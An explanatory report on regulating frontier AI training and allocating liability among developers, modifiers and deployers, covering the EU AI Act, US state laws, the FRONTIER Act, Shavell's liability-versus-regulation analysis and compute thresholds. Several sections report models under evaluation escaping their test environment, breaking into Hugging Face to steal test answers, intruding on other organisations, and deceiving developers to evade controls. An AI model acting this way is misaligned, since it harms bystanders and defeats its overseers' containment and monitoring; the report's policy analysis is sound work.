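# Regulating frontier AI training and allocating accountability among AI developers

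## How frontier models are trained and which laws now apply

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, able to write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs. Very few companies train such models, because training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The best known in the United States are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Governments have begun to place legal duties on these companies while they are still building a model, in addition to older rules for those who sell or use the finished product. They are also deciding who should be held responsible when a model causes harm: the company that trained it, one that later altered it, or one that deployed it.

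The European Union and several US states have enacted laws on frontier AI. The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements, and Congress has not passed the bills before it. Most of these measures give duties to particular companies at particular stages of a model's life, so this section describes the stages and companies first.

### From a training run to a release

A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, determine how the model turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output. Before training, the numbers are random and the output is gibberish. A training run sets the numbers by computation on data.

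The run begins with pre-training. The developer gathers trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code and splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training software feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this step across the whole collection. Predicting text well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, and the model acquires these during training, including abilities that nobody set out to teach it. A developer therefore does not know in advance exactly what a run will produce.

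Compute means the amount of calculation that goes into a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six FLOP per parameter per token: two for making the prediction and four for working out the correction. An invented model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would then need

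6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Fifty thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish the training run in about 70 days. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, long before anyone can test what the model can do. This is a large part of why several laws base their coverage on compute.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. Fine-tuning changes that by training the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to requests. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader, often another program, scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers tend to alternate between the two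 methods.

Reinforcement learning once added little to the compute used to train a model but now adds a lot, so a count that stops after pre-training can miss much of the total. Cumulative compute includes the later stages. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US Congress, would count the original run and any later "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The bill would also treat a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model of the relevant size, whether or not it ever releases one.

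A model has no single date of creation, because developers save and test copies of its weights throughout the training run. A usable model can exist for weeks or months before the public hears of it. During that time, the company's staff may use it internally to write code, run experiments or prepare data for its successor. Some models are only ever used internally.

Developers often release models in steps. Nextgov's *OpenAI's advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in late June 2026 it was working with government partners to assess the models, and opened them to the public in July. OpenAI added that it did not think this approach "should become the long-term default". It keeps models like these on servers it controls and lets customers send requests to them. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the parameters for anyone to download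 and run, and after that cannot withdraw the model or see what people do with it.

### What can go wrong before release

A model's weights are stored as computer files, which can be copied. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of the invented model above take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief would get the whole product of the training run without paying for it, and could remove much of the model's safety training with a little fine-tuning.

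A developer can cut off unauthorised access to a model once it finds out, but a stolen copy of the weights would go on working. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic looked into a report of unauthorised access to Mythos, which was then open only to a small pool of companies. Someone had reportedly gained access through a supplier's systems.

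Testing a model can itself cause harm. To measure a model's full ability in areas such as computer hacking, evaluators switch off the safeguards that ordinary customers meet and rely on the test environment to contain the model. This containment sometimes fails. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under internal evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins at three other organisations, one of them by a model still in internal research. Legal duties that began only at release would come too late for incidents involving a model at that stage.

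Internal use is the hardest of these dangers for outsiders to observe, because no customer or independent researcher can use the model. Staff may give the model access to the company's code, its computers and the training of the next model. A flaw in its behaviour could then spread to all three before anyone outside could find it.

Legislators have started to include these events in legal definitions. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", all of which can happen before any customer has used the model. The term covers theft of or unauthorised access to weights, loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

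The usual American term for the gravest dangers is "catastrophic risk", which has a narrow meaning. The FRONTIER Act defines it as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, engaging in serious criminal conduct without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks, alongside weapons, cyber attack and loss of control.

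### The parties

Suppose a developer trains a model in data centres owned by a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. A software firm, the downstream modifier, fine-tunes the model into a tool for finding security holes. A bank, the deployer, runs the tool on its own network. The tool strays into a hospital's network and locks its records, and a patient goes without treatment. The hospital and the patient are the injured parties, and neither has a contract with any of the other four.

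Each party in this chain knows and controls different things. The original developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found. The cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses, but often not what it is used for. The modifier may have weakened the developer's safeguards, on purpose or by accident, and the bank decided what the tool could access and who monitored it. The patient could not have prevented the harm and will struggle to prove which party was at fault. One company may hold several of these positions. Google, for example, trains models, rents out computing and builds the models into its own products.

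The legal terms do not match these roles exactly. EU law places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do many distinct tasks and be built into many products. The provider is normally the company that developed the model and put it on the European market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, anyone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the changes are significant. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

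### The instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Legal force | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | Binding law | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Binding state law | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted state law, not yet in effect | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted state law, not yet in effect | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
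| Executive Order 14409 | Directs federal agencies; voluntary for developers | 2 June 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | 29 September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Pending bill | Introduced 23 July 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | October 2023 to January 2025 |

Of the binding laws covered here, the EU AI Act applies in the most countries. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes a basic set of duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and a heavier set for providers whose models carry systemic risk. For the first year the duties applied, but the Commission could not enforce them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for "high-risk" uses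 of AI, but the law firm Steptoe points out that they did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Companies may sign a Code of Practice as a way of showing that they comply. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed it.

California's governor approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing the most serious risks of their models, and to report critical incidents.

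Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Most of them align the act with California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, but the two laws differ on penalties and oversight, among other things.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements take effect a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

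Lawyers disagree about how uniform these state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine regards them as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as another piece of an "emerging patchwork". The laws seem closer to a national standard on core duties and to a patchwork on audits, which only Illinois requires. An overview by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie also includes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

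President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day in office, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois, and no mandatory federal rule has replaced it.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can show the government certain models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements to show major models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, according to the Congressional Research Service's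 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The government kept the new framework confidential, and on 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page commitment to internal controls, outside audits and supervision by company boards. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI; the White House's December statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the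 accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The FRONTIER Act would make much of this federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led its introduction in the House on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no further action.

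The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act under a new number, and perhaps with a different text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is already reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, whereas the July version would block all new state duties on the same subjects. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

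The same deadline applies to rival bills such as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, under a Republican president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

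## Choosing whether to regulate training, use, companies or harm

Most of these laws and bills assume that a government should set special rules for frontier AI developers before anything goes wrong. A lawmaker starting afresh has four options. The first three are to regulate models and how companies train them, particular uses of AI such as screening job applicants, or the large companies that develop the models, whatever those companies do. The fourth is to leave the law as it is, so that developers answer for harm under the same laws as everyone else.

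### When rules do better than lawsuits

The standard analysis of this choice predates modern AI by decades. It comes from Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1983 working paper that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, compared safety regulation, which tells people in advance what precautions to take, with liability, which makes them pay for harm afterwards. Ideally, either would lead a company to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Four factors decide which comes closer:

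- whether the company or the government knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for the harm in full
- whether the company might never face a lawsuit
- what each system costs to run.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put the weakness of liability into a formula. A company that causes harm *h*, owns assets *y* and has a probability *q* of facing a lawsuit expects to pay

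*q* × min(*h*, *y*),

which is the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller, multiplied by the chance of a suit. Take an invented developer with $4 billion in assets, a model that could do $10 billion of damage, and an even chance that nobody sues. A $50 million precaution would cut the probability of the accident by one percentage point. Society gains $100 million from it on average (1% of $10 billion), but the developer saves only $20 million (1% of half of $4 billion), so it does not take the precaution.

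Regulation has a different weakness, which is that a regulator that cannot observe each company's circumstances has to set one standard for all of them, at best one suited to the average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on precautions and more dangerous ones too little. In Shavell's model, the best policy is usually to combine regulation with liability. The standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to exceed it. Liability alone is best only if companies are certain to be sued and able to pay in full. If either condition fails badly enough, regulation alone is best.

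For frontier developers, the knowledge factor favours liability, but less than in most industries. A developer knows far more than any agency about how it trained and tested a model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a shortage of technical expertise in government. But developers can also misinterpret what they observe. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts a UN-mandated scientific panel's finding about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. The panel found that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Shavell also found that when a regulator knows something companies do not, rules can correct for companies underestimating the risk. An agency that received incident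 reports from every developer might gain such knowledge.

The largest developers could pay for the damage from most accidents, but perhaps not from the worst. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quotes a September 2026 warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a swarm of AI agents might soon be able to take over the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

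The strongest argument for rules is that developers may escape lawsuits, because victims cannot sue if they do not know about an intrusion or who was behind it. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events in the break-in without identifying the model responsible. They learned whose it was because OpenAI came forward five days later. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026).

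Running costs depend on how many people the rules cover. Lawsuits cost nothing until someone is harmed, but then they are expensive. Shavell's *liability for accidents* (2008) cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. Regulation costs money every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US companies at the frontier, so supervising them would be cheap compared with supervising every business that uses AI.

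Together, the factors support a mixture of rules and liability, but they do not settle whether the rules should apply to models, uses or companies.

### Rules for models and their training

People who favour training rules argue that the law should act during training because that is when the danger arises. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a model's abilities may not be apparent even once it is finished. By the time a hospital uses the model, any flaw is built in, and the hospital has little means of finding or fixing it. Training rules put the work on the few companies able to do it and leave everyone else free to use the result. Amodei's November 2026 proposals follow this reasoning. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, they would require a developer to assess a frontier model's risks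 before training, internal use and release.

The best-known American attempt was California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cost of at least $100 million, to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that compute is a poor guide to danger. Soon after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, whose gains came from reinforcement learning and from extra computation while answering a question. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy, and two states could reasonably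 disagree about whether to count that computation.

A law could apply directly to models with dangerous abilities, but that would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A company that never tested whether its model could help make a weapon would have no test result that brought it under the law.

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that compute was only a rough proxy, meant to catch the next generation of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use proxies and that the most powerful future models will probably exceed any compute threshold set today, but they worry that many ordinary models will exceed it too. A regulator could keep adjusting the threshold, but this would not help with dangers that lie outside the model, such as a spy stealing the method behind a training run or an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems.

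### Rules for particular uses

The same model can draft a wedding speech and reject a mortgage application, but only the rejection can keep someone from buying a home. Advocates of use-based regulation would therefore write rules for lending, hiring or medicine and leave developers free to experiment without licences or technical standards.

The main objection is the burden on businesses that adopt AI. Texas legislators considered a bill of this kind, HB 1709, until March 2025, and legislators in at least a dozen states have proposed the same basic framework. HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and business users, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs, banking, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill defined "decision"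 so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees it. Asking a chatbot to help with the job description might also have required both. Some companies would have given up on AI, and others would have left every decision about it to senior managers, which tends to slow the spread of a new technology.

A narrower law would address much of this criticism. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that an impact assessment could be reasonable where an insurer lets an AI system decide claims. A legislature could require assessments only for final decisions of that kind.

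Narrowing the law does not address harm that occurs before a model has customers. A model may learn to deceive its developer during training, or a developer may use an unreleased model on the developer's own code and security. A use-based law could count testing and internal work as uses. It would then mostly regulate how AI developers run their businesses, which is close to what Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

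### Rules for the companies

Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, would apply frontier rules to companies based on the companies' characteristics. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year or plans to in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, because a model's safety depends on who can access it, what it is connected to and who is monitoring it. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so many of the rules apply to the bank. Suppose an AI developer has a very capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology, and a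 weaker model that has such knowledge. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the two are not safe working together. Assessing each model separately could miss this, whereas a duty on the company to manage its risks as a whole would cover it.

Regulating companies also avoids the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and reconnect existing models, so a law that required a report for each new one would invite disputes. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and between reports if it made a decision likely to add substantial risk. They leave open how strict the duties should be, listing options that range from disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

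A company might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, bankruptcy and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. They say less about dangerous abilities spreading to smaller developers. They argue that rules for the biggest companies would still be needed, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

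Close supervision also has risks. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* supports it but warns that regulators may fall under the influence of companies that know more and pay better, that regulators' remit may grow, and that they may use their discretion arbitrarily.

The FRONTIER Act borrows heavily from this approach. It still defines a frontier model by compute, but its strictest duties apply to companies that exceed thresholds for both revenue and spending. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research and escape those duties because it had nothing to sell yet.

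### Relying on existing law

President Trump argued against new rules in September 2026, after Amodei and other AI executives had called for a slowdown. In a post quoted in WVIA's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that the only guardrail needed is a strong and smart president. He added that the United States is ahead of China and that restrictions would help China catch up.

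David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argued in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without anyone's permission if they think their unreleased models are dangerous. He said they already have good reason to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to enormous product-liability claims and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. Sacks suspects that their real aim is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator and uses it against competitors. He had earlier compared federal testing of models to the queue at a licensing office, calling it a "DMV for AI", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026). He said that aircraft and drug regulators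 take years to approve products and that China would win in the meantime.

Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits burden startups more than large companies because an audit costs both about the same, whereas liability grows with a product's effects. As a precedent, it cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years.

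Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered the charge of regulatory capture in October 2025, saying that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The charge seems strongest against licensing, where an official can keep a competitor off the market, and much weaker against a law like California's, which mainly requires large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The charge is also hard to reconcile with Trump's own complaint that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it.

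Critics say nobody knows what the existing powers are. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. It says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the administration regularly uses unspecified criteria to prevent releases. When the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to its Mythos model, Ball called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

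Defenders of the present system can reply that it acted within hours and that an approval agency might take longer. But a later president would have the same discretion. Sacks himself predicted in November that Democrats would use a federal AI department to censor models. A statute with written criteria and a right to go to court would constrain officials of either party.

### An unreleased model that does damage

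The Hugging Face incident shows how the four approaches differ. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack with their safeguards reduced, in an environment connected to the outside only through another company's software. The models found a flaw in that software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test. One of the models was unreleased. Suppose it had acted alone and OpenAI had then shelved it.

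A training law would have applied if the model was trained with enough compute. It would have required OpenAI to have a safety plan, but a plan about the model's abilities might have overlooked the faulty software around it. The law might not have covered a group of small models doing the same thing.

A use-based law like the Texas bill would probably not apply. The model had no customers and made no decisions about anyone's job or loan, and Hugging Face was a bystander.

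A company-based law would apply regardless of the model's size or whether OpenAI released it. It could cover the test environment, the monitoring of network traffic and the response to the warning signs in May. It might not have prevented the break-in, since the engineers who saw those signs misunderstood them, but it could have required OpenAI to report the incident. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators should focus on management's decisions because talk of rogue agents hides the people who set up the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would not cover the same incident at a laboratory spending $200 million a year.

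Legal action of any kind depended on OpenAI identifying itself, as did the official inquiries. Hugging Face could sue under existing law, but Weil thinks it would have to use evidence held by OpenAI to prove that OpenAI's staff were careless, in a field with no settled standard of care. Sacks's "massive product-liability exposure" looks less certain here than it would for a product on sale. Hugging Face's chief executive said in July that the company would not take legal action for now (The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general.

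### What would favour one approach over another

The choice depends largely on how long dangerous abilities stay within a few companies. Townhall's column on regulatory capture put Meta's open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, and the gap matters for the gravest risks, rules for the largest developers would give society a few months to prepare. Lawmakers would then have to spend heavily on protecting infrastructure and consider restricting who may possess or use powerful models, which Ball and Ramakrishnan regard as a serious threat to personal liberty. If frontier models instead stay expensive to develop, rules for companies can cover most of the danger with little burden on anyone else.

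The choice also depends on the kind of harm. Break-ins during tests, stolen weights and misbehaviour inside a developer are reasons to regulate training or companies. Unfair loan refusals and bad medical advice are better handled where they happen, by people who understand lending and medicine.

Liability deserves more weight if victims can find out who harmed them and prove it, and Congress could help with both. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report that a draft Senate bill would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. A duty to report incidents would also give victims some of the evidence they now lack, so modest regulation could make lawsuits more effective.

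A government that cannot hire enough experts should be wary of writing detailed technical standards, and has more reason to rely on disclosure and the courts. Even a well-staffed agency would have to set standards that suit some companies badly. If Shavell's model is right, shielding developers from lawsuits in exchange for meeting such a standard would be a mistake, because the riskiest developers would lose their reason to do more than it requires. The model therefore supports Sacks's objection to an approval process that "supersedes product liability".

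## Setting the thresholds and checking the figures

A law that singles out frontier developers needs a test that companies can use to determine whether it applies to them, ideally before they start training. The most direct test would be how capable the model is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier AI this way, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. But they accept that cruder measures such as compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer and give results that companies can predict. They also warn that a slowdown in benchmark scores could leave very few systems within their definition, even if no model had become safer.

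The EU, California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act all start from compute, but they set different thresholds and add different criteria.

### The tests in use

The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower one helps a company work out whether its model is general-purpose, since the AI Act defines that only in broad terms. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn written prompts into images or video.

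The Commission chose 10²³ FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models after estimating the training compute of eight models with roughly one billion parameters. One has 3.8 billion parameters but is below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has only 600 million but exceeds it, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. However, a model that can only transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below the threshold.

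The upper threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The model's provider then has the heavier duties for systemic risk. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with benchmark results. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of the duty. The duties continue while the Commission decides.

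The standard of "most advanced" rises as models improve, but the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 is therefore presumed to be at the frontier even though it is probably far behind, and its provider has to file a notification and prove that the model is not at the frontier.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

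California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's upper threshold. A company that has trained a model above that threshold, or begun to, is a frontier developer. The fuller duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The FRONTIER Act would use the same compute threshold and divide developers into three tiers. According to the bill's text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a company would add up its revenue and AI development spending, including its affiliates', over the preceding 36 months, and would do so on the first day of every month. The spending includes training, security and evaluation.

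| Measure | Category | Test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language, images or video (a guide, with exceptions) |
| EU AI Act | Model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
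| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Very large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Models for government review | Classified test of cyber capabilities |

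The revenue tests keep start-ups out of the upper tiers, but their thresholds differ widely. Fifty million dollars over three years is about $17 million a year, so the bill's middle tier would reach companies far too small for California's upper tier. A developer that earned $100 million and spent $1.5 billion over three years would be "large" under the bill but not under California's rules.

Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test of what a model can do in cyber operations, rather than a compute threshold. Testing for the danger directly can catch a small specialised model that falls below every compute threshold and is still good at breaking into computers. But a developer cannot be sure of the result when it plans a training run. Because the test is secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials apply it evenly. The test is also not designed to find models that are dangerous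 in biology.

Another possible trigger is the number of users. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose it for harms that grow with use, such as bias, which a mediocre model can spread widely if enough people rely on it. Under the proposal, as described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, providers would report user numbers every month, those with only a few thousand users would be exempt, and a model with millions of users could come under extra oversight. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider reach when it designates a model, and presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. User numbers are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, though, because a model in internal use may have no outside users.

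Three invented companies show how far these tests diverge:

- A start-up has spent $2 billion, earned nothing and trained a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If it offers the model in Europe, it has the EU's heavier duties. In California and under the FRONTIER Act it would be in the lowest tier.
- A software company with $20 billion in annual revenue has trained nothing above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It also has the heavier duties in Europe, but neither American measure covers it.
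- A small laboratory has used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a general-purpose model that is exceptionally good at hacking. Both American compute tests miss it. The Commission could designate it, and the classified test might identify it if the laboratory volunteered.

Brundage and colleagues point out that any threshold will burden some harmless companies and miss some dangerous ones, and that people differ on which mistake they would rather tolerate. The EU covers many models and lets providers argue for an exemption. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover fewer models and don't let officials add a dangerous one trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

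### Two ways to measure compute

A developer can estimate the compute in a training run from the model or from the chips. The first method uses the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. For an invented model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data, pre-training takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice (the utilisation), and by the length of the run in seconds. Suppose the developer used 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, at 40% utilisation for 65 days:

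16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (65 × 86,400) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that it is usually between 20% and 60% for language models.

This cluster performs 6.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. It would pass the EU's lower threshold a little over four hours into the run and the upper one after 18 days.

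The two answers match here because the numbers are invented to match. When Erben and colleagues compared both methods for 23 models, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real model much like the invented one, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is only about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, which includes the extra work of processing long texts.

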